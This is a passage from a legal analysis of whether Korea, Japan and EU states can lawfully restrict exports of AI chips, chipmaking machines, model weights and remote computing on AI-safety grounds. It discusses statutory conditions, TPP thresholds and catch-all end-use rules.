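Some Korean practitioners believe that the government gained the power to act alone in 2024, not just a second way of working with others. The Chambers guide describes the July 2024 amendment to the Enforcement Decree as a legal basis for "unilateral export control measures independently of international regimes". It adds that the government had made no designation on this basis by August 2025. If this reading is right, the regime condition has practically disappeared, and a Korean minister could list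 an item for AI-safety reasons as freely as a Dutch minister could.

The July date raises a doubt because the list of amending decrees published with the Korean text has no entries between December 2023 and 8 October 2024. The guide may be referring to a draft, which the government can change before adopting it.

A more fundamental objection to the unilateral reading is that the decree cannot go beyond the Act. Under Article 75 of the Korean constitution, the president may issue decrees on matters that a statute has delegated within a specific scope, and under Article 37 only a statute may restrict citizens' freedoms. The Act delegates the naming of regimes and of equivalent cooperation, which is multilateral in the ministry's own account of the amendment. A decree might define that cooperation loosely, but if it required no foreign partners it would exceed the Act, and a court could refuse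 to apply it. The "etc." in the heading of Article 32 does not support the unilateral reading either, because the National Assembly's addition to the Act is enough to explain it.

The guide is right that Korea no longer has to wait for Wassenaar and can, in that sense, act on its own decision. The better view, however, is that a Korean minister still needs partner countries to list an item. Bae, Kim & Lee's 2026 briefing refers to comparable multilateral cooperation and does not mention a unilateral power. People often call the Dutch and Japanese controls of 2023 unilateral in the same sense, although the governments coordinated them with Washington.

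In practice the difference might be smaller. The minister first decides whether suitable cooperation exists, and much of the evidence would be diplomatic correspondence that an exporter never sees. Judges would probably defer to the ministry's account of what other governments had agreed, but would find this harder if no other government controlled the item.

The issue would most likely reach a court through a prosecution or a refused licence. According to Chambers, exporting a strategic item without a licence can bring up to five years in prison or a fine of three times the goods' value, and up to seven years or five times the value if the exporter intended proliferation. A defendant could argue that the notice was invalid because the minister had no power to list the item, and the constitution allows courts to examine the legality of regulations when a case depends on it. The guide describes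 recent convictions for exporting items such as parachutes, high-frequency amplifiers and surveillance camera source code without a licence, but nobody seems to have contested whether those items belonged on the list.

Equipment makers now have more reason to contest it. *Çip ihracatında izin krizi* (Oral, 2026) reported that some Korean licences for chip equipment that once took a few days were taking more than two months. Companies were also redesigning products to stay outside the controls, which raised their costs by up to 20 per cent.

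### What would count as equivalent cooperation

The number of states is the easiest part of the test to assess, though no Korean court is known to have ruled on it. "Multilateral" ordinarily means three or more, in Korean as in English, so a bilateral understanding with the United States would not be enough. There is no obvious reason to require many more. Wassenaar has 42 members and the Missile Technology Control Regime has 35, but an equivalent arrangement that had to be that large would take almost as long to build as a new regime, and the amendment would have achieved very little.

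Which countries belong to an arrangement probably matters more than how many. The regimes consist mainly of exporters and countries that hold the key technologies, according to *Multilateral instruments and standards for dual-use export controls*, a course on export control from the EU Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Consortium. Their members coordinate policy, share good practice, and exchange information about attempts to acquire goods illegally and licences they have refused. An arrangement among the few countries that make advanced lithography machines could closely resemble such a regime, more so than a larger one among thirty countries that make none.

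An arrangement like the understanding on chipmaking equipment that the United States, the Netherlands and Japan reached in early 2023 could qualify under the Korean amendment if Korea took part in it. That understanding included the main suppliers and led each of them to restrict similar machines. It had no secretariat or published text, but Wassenaar is not a treaty either, and the amendment refers to "cooperation", a looser term than "regime". Copying the others' lists would be a weaker basis, because Korea could do that without cooperating with them. Korea would want at least an exchange of letters in which the participants accepted the same technical thresholds and agreed to tell each other about refusals.

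To count as export control cooperation, an understanding on AI safety would first have to deal with exports. At a summit Korea co-hosted in May 2024, governments adopted the Seoul Declaration on safe, innovative and inclusive AI, but they did not agree to restrict sales of chips or machines. Such a declaration is not export control cooperation, however many states sign it. A promise to share research on dangerous AI systems would not qualify either, for the same reason.

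Suppose instead that Korea, Japan, the Netherlands and the United States agreed to require licences for certain chips because developers might lose control of the AI systems they train. An exporter would argue that the agreement is not equivalent to the regimes, which exist to keep weapons and their components out of the wrong hands. On that view, cooperation has to resemble the regimes in purpose as well as in form.

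The structure of Article 19(1) gives the minister a good reply to the exporter. The security ground already limits the purposes for which the minister may list an item. Requiring an equivalent arrangement to share the regimes' purpose would largely repeat that limit, whereas a test of membership, commitments and information exchange would add to it. A court could still accept the exporter's reading if it considered the fight against proliferation so central to the regimes that no arrangement without it is equivalent. The minister's position would be much safer if the four governments' text described a danger to international security and covered misuse for biological or chemical weapons as well as loss of control. An exporter's challenge would be most likely to succeed if the agreement covered only loss of control.

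### Special measures for treaty duties and human safety

To restrict exports without partner countries, the minister would have to use powers outside the strategic items system. Article 5 of the Act allows "special measures" (restrictions or bans on trade in particular circumstances), and Article 11 allows the minister to restrict designated goods for listed policy aims. Neither article refers to the export control regimes.

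| Power | Condition | Known use for exports |
|---|---|---|
| Article 5(4) | A duty to maintain international peace and security under treaties and generally accepted international law | Sanctions |
| Article 5(4-2) | International cooperation for peace has drastically changed trading conditions and harms or threatens Korean trade | None known |
| Article 5(5) | Protection of human life, health and safety, of animals and plants, of the environment or of domestic resources | None known for strategic technology |
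| Article 11 | Treaty obligations, biological resources, economic cooperation, defence supplies, science and technology, or other aims of trade and industrial policy set by decree | Whale meat, stone, dog fur, silica sand and steel |

These conditions come from the 2016 text. Later accounts are less detailed but consistent with it. The June 2022 version, issued under the Ministry of Trade, Industry and Energy (2022), gives Article 5 the same title. *K-Content Law*, a summary by KOCCA, Korea's agency for the content industries, refers to the Act as of October 2024 and still lists war, natural disasters and international peace and security among the occasions for special measures.

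The treaty-duty ground in Article 5(4) is the one the government uses most visibly. It is the evident basis for a public notice on special trade measures for international peace and security, which Chambers calls a key tool for implementing UN and allied sanctions. An ally's sanctions do not by themselves create a treaty duty for Korea, so the government either interprets its treaty duties broadly or relies on other provisions as well.

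No treaty is known to require Korea to restrict exports because of the dangers of AI. The closest binding text is Security Council resolution 1540, which requires every state to maintain effective export controls on materials related to nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. The resolution defines related materials as items that treaties and multilateral arrangements cover or that appear on national control lists, and that could be used to design, develop, produce or use such weapons or their means of delivery. A minister could argue that computing power qualifies because someone could use it to design a pathogen, but Korea would first need a valid reason to put the chip on its list. This makes the argument nearly circular in the machine case, and it does not help in the chip case, where nobody is trying to make a weapon.

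A government under American pressure would be tempted to use Article 5(4-2). In 1969 the Tokyo court refused to let Japan justify strategic controls by the commercial harm that would follow if its partners retaliated, but Article 5(4-2) expressly treats some harm of this kind as a ground for restriction. However, the harm must come from international cooperation for peace and security, and a threat from Washington alone, as in the MATCH Act, does not obviously count as such cooperation. Like the diplomatic argument in EU law, this ground is also not an AI-safety reason, because it protects trade.

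Article 5(5), which covers the protection of human life, health and safety, fits an AI-safety reason more directly than any other Korean provision. It does not require a weapon, a hostile state or a foreign partner, and it would cover accidents as well as attacks. The text limits the resources it protects to "domestic" ones but sets no such limit on people, so the minister could perhaps also rely on deaths abroad. A danger confined to a foreign city would still be a doubtful reason for a Korean trade restriction.

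The procedure for measures to protect health and safety is more demanding than the one for strategic items. Article 6 of the Republic of Korea's *Enforcement Decree of the Foreign Trade Act* (2017) requires the minister to investigate the facts before taking such a measure. The minister must announce the investigation publicly, finish it within a year and, if the investigation requires it, consult the trading partner concerned. The minister then consults other ministries and gives public notice of the measure. Measures that implement treaty duties need no such investigation. The October 2024 version of the decree has an Article 6 with the same title, and no change to these steps is known.

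Anyone with an interest in the case may also petition for a measure on health and safety grounds, and the minister has 30 days to decide whether to investigate. A Korean research institute worried about AI could petition, though it might have trouble showing an interest of its own in the export of a particular chip.

An investigation would give the government a public record of its evidence, which a court would find more persuasive than a brief statement in a notice. But Article 6 requires an inquiry into "the relevant facts", and there are still few facts about loss of control. The decree also describes the measures as restrictions on trade with a trading partner country, so a rule for all destinations would leave the minister unsure whom to consult.

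Exporters' best objection would be that Article 5(5) must not become a way around Article 19(1). The National Assembly required international backing for controls on sensitive technology and relaxed that requirement only slightly in 2024. If the minister could list the same technology unilaterally by calling it a matter of safety, the requirement would have no effect. The "health and life" ground in the EU's general export rules raises the same problem.

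The minister could answer that the two articles deal with different dangers. Article 19(1) governs items that threaten peace and national security, and nothing in Article 5 excludes items that might also qualify as strategic. This argument seems right for a temporary ban after a serious incident, such as an AI system escaping its developer's control in a foreign data centre. Unlike Japan's one-month suspension power, Article 5 has no time limit, but its title and its other grounds, which include war, natural disaster and a partner's breach of Korea's rights, suggest that it is meant for responding to particular events. A permanent licence requirement based on a forecast would look much more like an attempt to avoid the conditions of Article 19(1).

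### Restrictions under Article 11

Article 11 suits permanent rules better. The minister designates the goods in a public notice, and exporters apply for approval, which normally lasts one year. The minister can limit quantities, prices, specifications and destinations. Goods can fall under both Article 11 and the strategic-item controls, but an exporter who already has a licence for a strategic item does not need a separate approval.

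The aims of Article 11 are much less suitable for AI safety. The treaty ground fails for the same reason as before. "Development of science and technology" might justify keeping scarce equipment at home, but not stopping a foreign laboratory from building a dangerous system. A minister could describe a control adopted at an ally's request as economic cooperation with a trading partner, but that reason would again be diplomatic.

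The open-ended ground lets the president add other aims by decree, so the government could act without the National Assembly. But any new aim must be necessary for "trade and industrial policies". Protecting people from an uncontrollable AI system is neither trade policy nor industrial policy, and the constitutional limits on decrees also apply here.

The government has used Article 11 for modest purposes. *Sanctions 2025* (Kim, Kim and Kim, 2025) lists whale meat, natural granite and sandstone, and dog fur as banned exports, and certain silica sand, marble and steel products as exports that need approval. The article also covers imports of some aircraft, satellites, spacecraft and parachutes. These examples reflect conservation, supply and trade policy. They do not rule out applying Article 11 to advanced technology, but using it to control AI chips would give it a new role.

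### The machine case and the chip case

In the machine case, the minister can probably satisfy the condition in Article 19(1) if the Netherlands, Japan and the United States already control the same machines and Korea has coordinated its list with theirs. If only Korea wants to control a machine, the control would fail under that article, even with a strong safety argument.

Korea's partners have acted mainly on military grounds, so an exporter could object that Korea may not rely on an arrangement against military use to pursue AI safety. The minister could fairly answer that Article 19(1) ties the designation of items to the regimes or to equivalent cooperation and deals with purpose separately. On that reading, Korea could list the same machines as its partners for its own security reason. The result is less certain if "in accordance with" also means respecting the partners' reasons for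 agreeing. Korea would then need an arrangement that mentioned AI misuse.

If the international condition is met, the misuse argument should fit the security ground about as easily as in Japan. Licensing would also work, because the 2024 amendment introduced penalties for breaching a conditional permit. The minister could therefore enforce conditions on a chipmaker's own sales, like those suggested for a Dutch order.

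Korea already requires licences for certain AI chips, at the same performance thresholds as the Dutch order of October 2024. A threshold shared with several partners could satisfy the Foreign Trade Act's international condition even if Korea adopted it to prevent loss of control over AI. But if the minister concluded that safety required halving the total processing performance (TPP) threshold and no partner agreed, the lower threshold would exceed the minister's power under the Act.

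Memory chips illustrate the problem because they are where Korea has the most influence, and TPP does not measure them. The United States has controlled exports of high-bandwidth memory, which AI processors use, since December 2024. A Korean minister who wanted to do the same for safety reasons could not rely on the American rule, because one country's control is not multilateral cooperation.

Loss of control also has to count as a threat to international peace and security or to national security. This is easier to show than under Japan's Article 48 because the Korean test includes national security, so the minister could rely on danger to people and essential services in Korea. The licensing provisions offer less support. Chambers reports that the minister may cancel a licence after changes in the international situation such as war, terrorism or concerns about weapons of mass destruction.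 These examples do not include an AI accident, and the exporter would argue that it is a different kind of event.

If no partners agreed, Article 5(5) would be the minister's best remaining option in the chip case, and it would be most convincing as a temporary measure after an incident. In the machine case, it would face the same objection that the minister was using it to avoid Article 19(1), and there would be more steps between the export and the harm.

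The National Assembly could remove the international condition by allowing the minister to designate items for national security without reference to regimes or partners. It would not need authorization under a higher body of law like the EU's. Adding catastrophic harm from AI to the security ground would solve the easier problem but leave the international condition in place. Even the limited change in 2024 took effect almost seven months after the vote, and the matching decree came seven weeks later.

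## What can be listed: machines, chips, model weights and remote computing

An export control list describes things by what they are or what they can do. For example, Annex I, the common EU list, covers a dry-etching machine with a pulsed radio-frequency power source, gas valves that switch in less than 300 milliseconds, and a wafer holder with at least twenty separately controlled temperature elements (European Commission, *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2003*, 2025). The entry is for equipment that makes semiconductor devices or materials, but it does not mention how the resulting chips might be used or what harm could follow. AI chips can be listed in the same way, and an exporter then needs a licence to send them whether the recipient is a hospital or an army.

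Some entries mention a purpose, but only as a feature of the item. Annex I covers certain signal converters "usable in missiles", and its entry for chips that withstand extreme temperatures exempts those designed for civil cars and trains. In November 2025 METI, the Japanese trade ministry, limited its entry for spray dryers to machines that can dry toxins or disease-causing microbes. CISTEC notes that the Australia Group's text has no such wording. A government worried about AI could do the same, for example by exempting chips designed for cars, and the list would still not mention AI safety.

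This flexibility does not make AI safety a lawful reason for an entry, because the reason is separate from the list. Two countries could adopt identical chip entries, one for military reasons and the other for AI safety, and courts could uphold the first and strike down the second. The text of an entry may not show which reason applied. When the Commission added AI chips to Annex I, it cited the member states' commitments to control additional items, without naming any danger.

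If the control list already covers an item, a government concerned about AI safety can require a licence to export it without justifying the requirement again. The government's reason matters when it refuses a licence, attaches a condition to one, or extends the list to weaker chips.

### Calculating a chip's performance

The EU and Japan now define total processing performance (TPP) in almost the same words:

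TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation

MacTOPS is the theoretical peak number of multiply-accumulate operations, in trillions, that a chip can perform per second. Each operation multiplies two numbers and adds a third, and these operations make up most of the work of training an AI model. The formula contains a 2 because manufacturers' data sheets count each multiply-accumulate as two operations. An exporter using the data sheet speed can therefore skip the doubling and multiply that speed by the bit length, which is the size in bits of the largest number going into the multiplication.

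A chip that performs 375 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers has a TPP of 375 × 16, or 6,000. A chip that performs 750 trillion per second on 8-bit numbers also has a TPP of 6,000. In the formula's units, the first chip has 187.5 MacTOPS and the second has 375.

The exporter adds up the results for all the processing units on the chip. If the chip can work at several bit lengths, the highest result counts. The speed used is the highest that the manufacturer claims in a manual or brochure, excluding gains from sparsity. Sparsity is a shortcut that skips zeros and can double the advertised figure.

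The Commission's worked example wrongly gives 300 trillion operations per second at 16 bits as enough to reach a TPP of 6,000, when 300 × 16 is only 4,800. METI made a related mistake, giving the correct speed of 375 trillion but putting the number of MacTOPS at 150, which it later corrected to 187.5. The Commission's error could affect Nvidia's A100 chip, which performs 312 trillion operations per second at 16 bits on Nvidia's published figures and so has a TPP of 4,992. The formula excludes the A100 from the list, but the example suggests that it is covered. The formula should prevail because it is the definition and the example only illustrates it, but a prosecutor would have difficulty blaming an exporter who was confused.

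TPP is easy for exporters to calculate, but it measures danger less well. It describes one chip, whereas the power of an AI system depends partly on how many chips the developer uses and for how long. Three A100s have almost the same combined TPP as one much newer H200. According to Allen and Goldston, the Chinese company DeepSeek reportedly trained a leading model in 2024 on stockpiled A100s. A minister who set the threshold at 6,000 because of the risk of losing control of AI would have to explain why a large order of chips just below it was safe.

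### Japan's rule since February 2026

METI first listed AI chips on 28 May 2025. The entry covered chips that had a TPP of 6,000 or more and exchanged data with other chips (apart from ordinary working memory) at 600 gigabytes per second or more. Since 14 February 2026 the transfer rate condition no longer applies, and the entry covers integrated circuits with one or more digital processor units and a TPP of 6,000 or more. METI's slides of December 2025 show the new wording beside the deleted wording. Its revised notice on interpretation confirms the change, because it also removes the instructions for measuring the transfer rate.

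The second condition had a known weakness. The United States used a similar one in its controls of October 2022, and Nvidia responded with chips for China that calculated about as fast as its best products but exchanged data more slowly. One was the H800, on which DeepSeek trained its R1 model. The United States did not restrict the H800 until October 2023. Nvidia's specifications show how much difference the second condition makes:

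| Chip | Trillion operations per second at 16 bits | TPP | Chip-to-chip link, gigabytes per second | Japan's entry until February 2026 | Japan's entry now |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 312 | 4,992 | 600 | Not covered | Not covered |
| H800 | About 990 | About 15,800 | 400 | Not covered | Covered |
| H200 | About 990 | About 15,800 | 900 | Covered | Covered |

METI called the change a revision of wording, but CISTEC classified it as a relaxation because it deleted three of the old entry's four branches. Those three covered analogue computing units, certain digital ones, and combinations of different kinds. The Korean law firm Bae, Kim & Lee (BKL) regards the equivalent Korean change as an expansion, because chips with slow connections lose their exemption. CISTEC and BKL are each right about part of the change, but developers train advanced AI almost entirely on digital chips, so the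 new rule is broader for the purposes of AI safety.

CISTEC also reports that the new wording came from an agreement among allies and like-minded countries, outside the Wassenaar Arrangement. In April 2024 a METI advisory panel had recommended starting such controls early with partners when politics prevented consensus in the export control regimes. Japan's chip entry is therefore a good precedent for listing items without Russia's consent, but a weaker one for listing them without any partners. It is not a precedent for listing items on AI-safety grounds, because METI had explained the original entry by the risk of military diversion.

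### Korea's proposed notice

Korea's trade ministry proposed the same change on 13 July 2026. It would replace entry 3A903, which covers "integrated circuits for implementation of artificial intelligence". This wording is unusually direct about AI, but it identifies a kind of chip without any reference to its dangers. Entry 3A903 has the same two conditions as Japan's original entry. The new entry, 3A501.a.16, would depend on TPP alone, with the threshold still at 6,000. A separate entry would cover computers and assemblies containing such chips, so that an exporter could not avoid the control by shipping a complete server.

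BKL sees the emphasis shifting from how well chips work together to how much each can compute. Companies would find it harder to stay outside the controls by limiting the connections between chips, and would have to recheck their AI accelerators and other specialised processors. The new entry would close the H800 loophole, but connection speed is also relevant to the risk of losing control of AI, because developers train the largest models on many connected chips.

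The notice would also add chipmaking equipment, much of which the Netherlands and Japan had listed in 2023. The additions include machines for growing layers of silicon or silicon-germanium, more lithography machines, pellicles for extreme ultraviolet lithography, and eight kinds of deposition equipment. If the Korean government wanted to adopt the machine case, it could use the technical descriptions in this list, which its partners already use.

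The ministry would also move into the notice the contents of the undertaking that exporters already sign when they apply for a licence. An exporter would have to verify the identity of the purchaser, the final recipient and the end user before applying. If doubts about identity or intended use arose later, even after the deal was complete, the exporter would have to suspend any further exports to that party and consult the licensing authority. It would also have to consult the authority before agreeing to a resale abroad. These duties could help stop chips from reaching a buyer the authority had not approved, but they would not require exporters to ask how carefully an AI developer tests its models.

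The ministry expected the notice to take effect on 1 September 2026, after a comment period that ended on 12 August. It is unclear whether it did. Yoon & Yang's *Key Considerations for Exporters Amid Heightened Enforcement of Strategic Item Controls* (2026), published on 4 September, warned that exporters were failing to keep up with newly designated items but did not mention the chip entry. If the notice is not yet in force, a chip like the H800 still falls outside the Korean entry. Exporters have good reason to check. Korean customs found illegal exports of strategic items worth 243 billion won in the first five months of 2026, and a company that ships without a licence can lose the right to export such items for up to three years.

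### Finland's entry and the common EU list

Finland put AI chips on its national list in September 2024. In Aalto University's unofficial translation (2024), entry 3A901.c has a threshold of 6,000 and names graphics processors and tensor processors, which are chips specialised for neural network arithmetic. The Finnish list is an annex to an act of parliament, whereas the Dutch list is a ministerial order.

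The Dutch national list has had no entry for AI chips since November 2025, when the separate order of October 2024 lapsed. The Netherlands does not need one for the most powerful chips, because Annex I applies directly in every EU member state. Entry 3A501.a.16 of Annex I covers chips with a TPP of 6,000 or more, and another entry covers the computers that contain them. A Dutch company therefore needs a licence to export an H200 from the EU.

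Finland has kept its own entry because its wording differs from the EU entry's. *Update to EU control list of dual-use items enters into force*, from Finland's Ministry for Foreign Affairs, says that exporters must use the EU entry wherever it applies, and the national entry only for chips that the EU entry does not cover. If the Finnish entry resembles Japan's original one, those are probably mainly analogue chips. The separate entry therefore does not show that Finland controls ordinary AI chips more strictly than the Netherlands does.

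A Dutch minister could use Article 9 to control chips below the EU threshold, since the article applies to items outside Annex I. A licence requirement for every chip with a TPP between 3,000 and 6,000 would cover the A100. The minister would need a lawful reason to impose it, and its legality would be disputed.

### Model weights

Model weights are the numbers that an AI model learns during training. Anyone who has the files containing them and enough computing power can run the model without the developer's permission. Further training can also remove many of the model's safeguards. Weights therefore bring someone much closer to misusing a model than chips or chipmaking machines do, because the model is already trained.

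The United States created a list entry for model weights, 4E091, in January 2025 as part of its AI Diffusion Framework, a set of worldwide controls on chips and models. The Commerce Department announced in May 2025 that it would withdraw the framework, but the framework was still formally in the regulations in February 2026 (Baker McKenzie, 2026). The common EU list has no equivalent entry, and neither Japan nor Korea is known to have adopted one.

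EU law has long treated sending software and technology abroad electronically as a form of export. The recitals of *Council Regulation (EC) No 428/2009* (Council of the European Union, 2009), which the present Regulation replaced, already called for controls on transmission by electronic media, fax or telephone. The present Regulation also covers making software or technology available in electronic form to people outside the EU. A Dutch company that let a customer in Singapore download a listed program would therefore be exporting it, even if the company never actively sent the file.

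This part of the definition covers only software and technology, however, and weights fit neither term neatly. Annex I defines software as a collection of programs, and a program as a sequence of instructions a computer can carry out. Weights are numbers that a program uses. Technology means specific information necessary for developing, producing or using goods, but the weights of a language model do not explain how to make or operate a chip. If weights were neither software nor technology, sending them over the internet would not count as an export, although mailing a hard drive containing them abroad might.

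A court would probably try to avoid such an odd result. The code that runs a model is often short and widely available, while the weights determine nearly everything the model does, so it is reasonable to treat the two as one program. Another solution is to classify weights as technology, as the American entry does with the letter E in its number. A Dutch minister could reduce the doubt by listing "software, including its trained parameters" and specifying the amount of computation used in training. The minister would use the Strategic Services Act for electronic transfers and would still have to show that the model had a possible military use.

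A Dutch list entry for model weights would probably not cover models whose developers had already released them for anyone to download. Annex I does not control software "in the public domain", meaning software that anyone may obtain and pass on freely. According to Lester, the general notes and definitions in Annex I also apply to national lists. If the government is concerned about misuse by anyone at all, controls on individual exports can do least about these models.

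The government might try to control the release itself, because weights are not public until somebody publishes them. A Dutch court accepted similar reasoning in 2013, when it held that researchers in Rotterdam needed an export licence to publish a paper on how bird flu could become transmissible between mammals. An appeal court set the ruling aside in 2015 on procedural grounds, so the question remains unsettled. The legal basis for control was also firmer in that case than it would be for weights, because the virus was already on the EU list and instructions for modifying it could clearly count as technology.

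In Japan, the statute itself makes model weights difficult to list. Article 25 of the Foreign Exchange and Foreign Trade Act covers technology for designing, making or using particular kinds of goods, and METI's technology entries refer back to entries for goods. When METI listed modules containing programmable chips in February 2026, for example, it also controlled the information needed to design and make them, but not programs. METI could argue that weights are technology for using a computer because a computer needs them to run the model, but the same argument would cover almost any data file. A court that read the Act as strictly as the Tokyo court did in 1969 would probably reject that argument, so the Diet would be wise to add weights to the Act expressly.

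Of the three countries, South Korea has the legal definition best suited to model weights. Yoon & Yang explain that strategic items can include software, blueprints and technical data in electronic form. The Enforcement Decree of the Foreign Trade Act also lets the minister specify other digital data, which could easily include weights. The obstacle is again the need for partners, because no export control regime is known to list model weights and the United States listed them unilaterally.

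### Remote computing

A developer can train a model without owning chips. It can rent time on chips in someone else's data centre, send its data over the internet and receive the results. If a developer in a third country rents H200s in Amsterdam, no chip crosses a border, so a control on chip exports would not stop it from building the same system it could build with its own chips.

EU export control law hardly covers such a rental. The cloud company provides computing power, which is neither a good that leaves the EU nor, in itself, software or technology. The law could apply if the company also gave the customer access to a listed program. The Regulation's separate rule on technical assistance applies only to assistance connected with listed items and with certain weapons or military uses, although its definition of such assistance arguably includes renting out computers, since it extends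 to "any other technical service". Member states cannot use Article 9 to control these rentals for AI safety reasons, because it lets them control the export of items and does not mention services.

In Japan, Article 25 has the same limit when the provider supplies computing time without any listed technology. However, a cabinet decision under Article 10 would give the government power over services to foreign customers. The Act defines these services broadly, as the provision of labour or benefits, and computing time on a Japanese server seems to qualify. Japan could therefore restrict remote computing without a new statute if the cabinet could meet Article 10's high threshold.

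Korea's Foreign Trade Act includes certain services in its definition of trade, which gives the minister a possible argument for controlling cloud computing. The argument is uncertain because the strategic items list follows the international export control regimes and consists of goods, software and technology. To add computing time as a service, the minister would have to show that the decree covers this kind of service and that other governments had agreed to restrict it. An agreement that covers only chips might not be enough.

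Ordinary chip controls reach some remote computing indirectly. A company needs a licence to ship H200s from the Netherlands to a data centre outside the EU, and the authority could grant it on the condition that the data centre screens its customers. This works only for chips exported after the control takes effect, so it does not cover chips already abroad or those in European data centres.

A control on weights could cover part of what remains. If a foreign customer trained a model in Amsterdam and then downloaded it abroad, the weights would leave the EU electronically, and the customer would need a licence if weights were on a control list. The customer could avoid this by leaving the model on the Dutch server and using it from abroad. It is debatable whether the Dutch company would then be making software available to someone outside the EU, because the customer would receive only the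 model's answers. A licence for the download would in any case come late for preventing loss of control, since the system might already be dangerous during training. A government worried about that danger would do better to regulate data centres on its own territory under domestic law, with the same rules for local and foreign customers.

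## Controls on unlisted goods that depend on the end use

Data centres need much equipment that no control list describes, including pumps, power supplies and cooling systems. Companies can normally export these goods without a licence. End-use controls can require a licence for unlisted goods, but in the EU, Japan and South Korea they apply only when certain conditions set by law are met, most of them connected with weapons. If none is met, the exporter does not need a licence, so the authority cannot stop the export by refusing one, even if it is worried about the buyer.

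### The EU's triggers

Article 4 of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2021/821* (2021) requires an exporter to have a licence for an unlisted dual-use item once the authority has told it that the item is or may be intended for certain uses. The broadest of these is use "in connection with" chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, or missiles that can carry them. This includes items that do not become part of the weapon, and the rule applies to every destination.

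The trigger for military end use is much narrower and applies only if the buyer's country or the destination is under an arms embargo. The Regulation defines military end use as building the item into military goods, using production or test equipment to develop, make or maintain such goods, or using unfinished products in an arms factory. Ordinary office computers for a general staff fall outside this definition. Article 4 also covers parts for military goods that were illegally exported from the EU.

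An exporter who knows of such a use must tell the authority, which decides whether to require a licence. Member states may also require a licence when an exporter has grounds to suspect such a use.

Article 5, on surveillance technology for repression and similar abuses, works the same way, but applies only to items "specially designed to enable the covert surveillance of natural persons". A general-purpose AI chip does not meet that description, even if a police force plans to use it to track dissidents.

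### Japan's catch-all rules and the 2025 revision

Japan introduced its catch-all control for weapons of mass destruction (WMD) in April 2002. Row 16 of the table in the export order (Japanese Law Translation's 2023 English text) covers goods not listed in the other rows. These goods are exempt from licensing unless the exporter's own information meets the weapons-related conditions in a ministerial ordinance, or METI notifies the exporter that it must apply for a license.

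The control for conventional arms used to be weak, because exports to most countries needed a licence only after METI sent a notice. As CISTEC (2025) explained, this put conscientious companies at a disadvantage. A company that consulted METI about a sale might receive a notice, while a competitor that did not consult METI could ship without a licence.

METI changed the rules for conventional arms with effect from 9 October 2025:

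| Destination | Before | Since 9 October 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| 27 trusted "Group A" countries | Outside the catch-all rules | METI can send a notice if it suspects diversion |
| Countries under a UN arms embargo | Use test for all goods except food and timber | Use test and user test for the same goods |
| Other countries | Licence only after a notice | Use test and user test for specified goods |

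The use test concerns whether the goods will serve to develop, make or use conventional arms, and the user test concerns whether the buyer does such work or has done it before. Customs codes identify the specified goods, which include integrated circuits and some measuring instruments. METI explained in its replies to public comments that one code covers a kind of instrument found in Russian weapons in Ukraine. A company that commented on the draft took the specified goods to exclude chipmaking machines, and METI did not correct it.

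METI interprets both tests fairly narrowly. METI (2025) defines a military vehicle as one designed exclusively for armed forces, so an ordinary car that an army drives does not count unless it is fitted with a gun mount or similar equipment. Parts for a general-purpose machine that will later make weapons are too remote from the weapons to meet the use test. The user test applies to each legal entity separately. A company with an arms division meets it even if the goods are for its civilian division, but a company does not meet it just because its parent makes arms. If the use is clearly civilian, the exporter needs no licence even if the buyer meets the user test.

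METI also publishes a Foreign User List of organisations about which it has unresolved weapons concerns. The version in force from 9 October 2025 names 835 organisations in 15 countries and regions, 87 more than before, and is the first to include conventional arms, according to a METI announcement republished by CISTEC. Exporters can sell to a listed organisation, but they need a licence unless the goods clearly will not contribute to weapons. They must still check buyers that are not on the list. METI could not use the list against careless AI developers, because a listing has legal effect only through the weapons tests.

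### Korea's situational permission

Korea's catch-all rule is Article 19(3) of the Foreign Trade Act. Under the 2016 text, an exporter needs "situational permission" for unlisted goods with a high potential for use in WMD or the missiles that carry them. The requirement applies only if the exporter knows that the importer or end user intends such a use, or suspects it because of one of thirteen circumstances. Twelve of these are familiar warning signs, such as a buyer that avoids questions about end use, refuses installation and training, or orders goods unrelated to its business.

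The thirteenth is a catch-all for other cases that the minister announces because of a change in the international situation or a sudden event that harms national security. It appears in a list of reasons for suspecting that a buyer wants WMD, which suggests that the minister may use it to add a new warning sign but not a new kind of danger, although its wording alone could cover an alarming advance in AI.

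Article 20 also supports a wider reading. It lets traders ask the authorities whether their goods are "subject to situational permission under Article 19 (3) 13", which treats the residual clause as a source of controlled items, not just a warning sign about buyers. Practice since Russia's invasion of Ukraine supports this reading too. According to Yoon & Yang, the number of items needing this permission for Russia rose from 57 in 2022 to 1,402 by September 2026. It is very unlikely that all of these items have a high potential for use in WMD.

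Korea seems to control conventional military risks for a few destinations but to have no general rule on conventional arms like Japan's. Yoon & Yang still define catch-all items only by reference to WMD and their delivery systems, which suggests that the general test has not changed. For Russia and Belarus, however, The Asia Business Daily describes the controlled goods as items with possible military uses. Chambers reports that Korea has exempted some medical devices for Russia because they carry a low risk of "military diversion". A draft application form limits the choice of country for catch-all items to Iran, Syria, Pakistan, Russia and Belarus.

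### The single-shipment case

In the single-shipment case, a company wants to send cooling systems to a civilian AI developer abroad. Suppose the authority has good evidence of poor safety practices: the developer gives untested models access to the internet and does not screen its customers. The authority has no evidence of a weapons project or a military customer.

Under EU law, the cooling system is a dual-use item, because it would work just as well in a military data centre. Article 4 does not cover its export, however, because the developer wants to cool computers that train a commercial model, and the article has no trigger for a use that is peaceful but dangerous. Article 5 does not cover the cooling system whatever its intended use, because nobody designed it for surveillance.

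A Dutch minister might try to ban the shipment under Article 9, which allows measures other than lists. The exporter could object that one-off bans would make the limits in Article 4 pointless. Article 4 also preserves the member states' power under the general export rules to protect human health and life. Protecting health and life fits the concern better, but the Dutch Strategic Goods Decree does not include that ground, so the minister would need another basis in national law.

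In Japan, whether the catch-all rules cover an export depends first on where the developer is. The United States is in Group A, so exports to developers there are outside the rules unless METI sends a notice. METI (2025) describes Group A countries as those that have joined the weapons treaties and all the export control regimes and that run effective catch-all controls. These criteria do not include how well a country supervises its AI companies.

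If the developer is in Singapore, which is not in Group A, the shipment does not meet the weapons tests because neither the use nor the user is connected with weapons. METI cannot use a notice to control the shipment either, because a notice also requires a likely weapons use. The exporter might not know about the developer's safety record. METI (2025) expects exporters to judge by documents they have obtained in the normal course of business, such as contracts and brochures, and does not generally require them to look for more.

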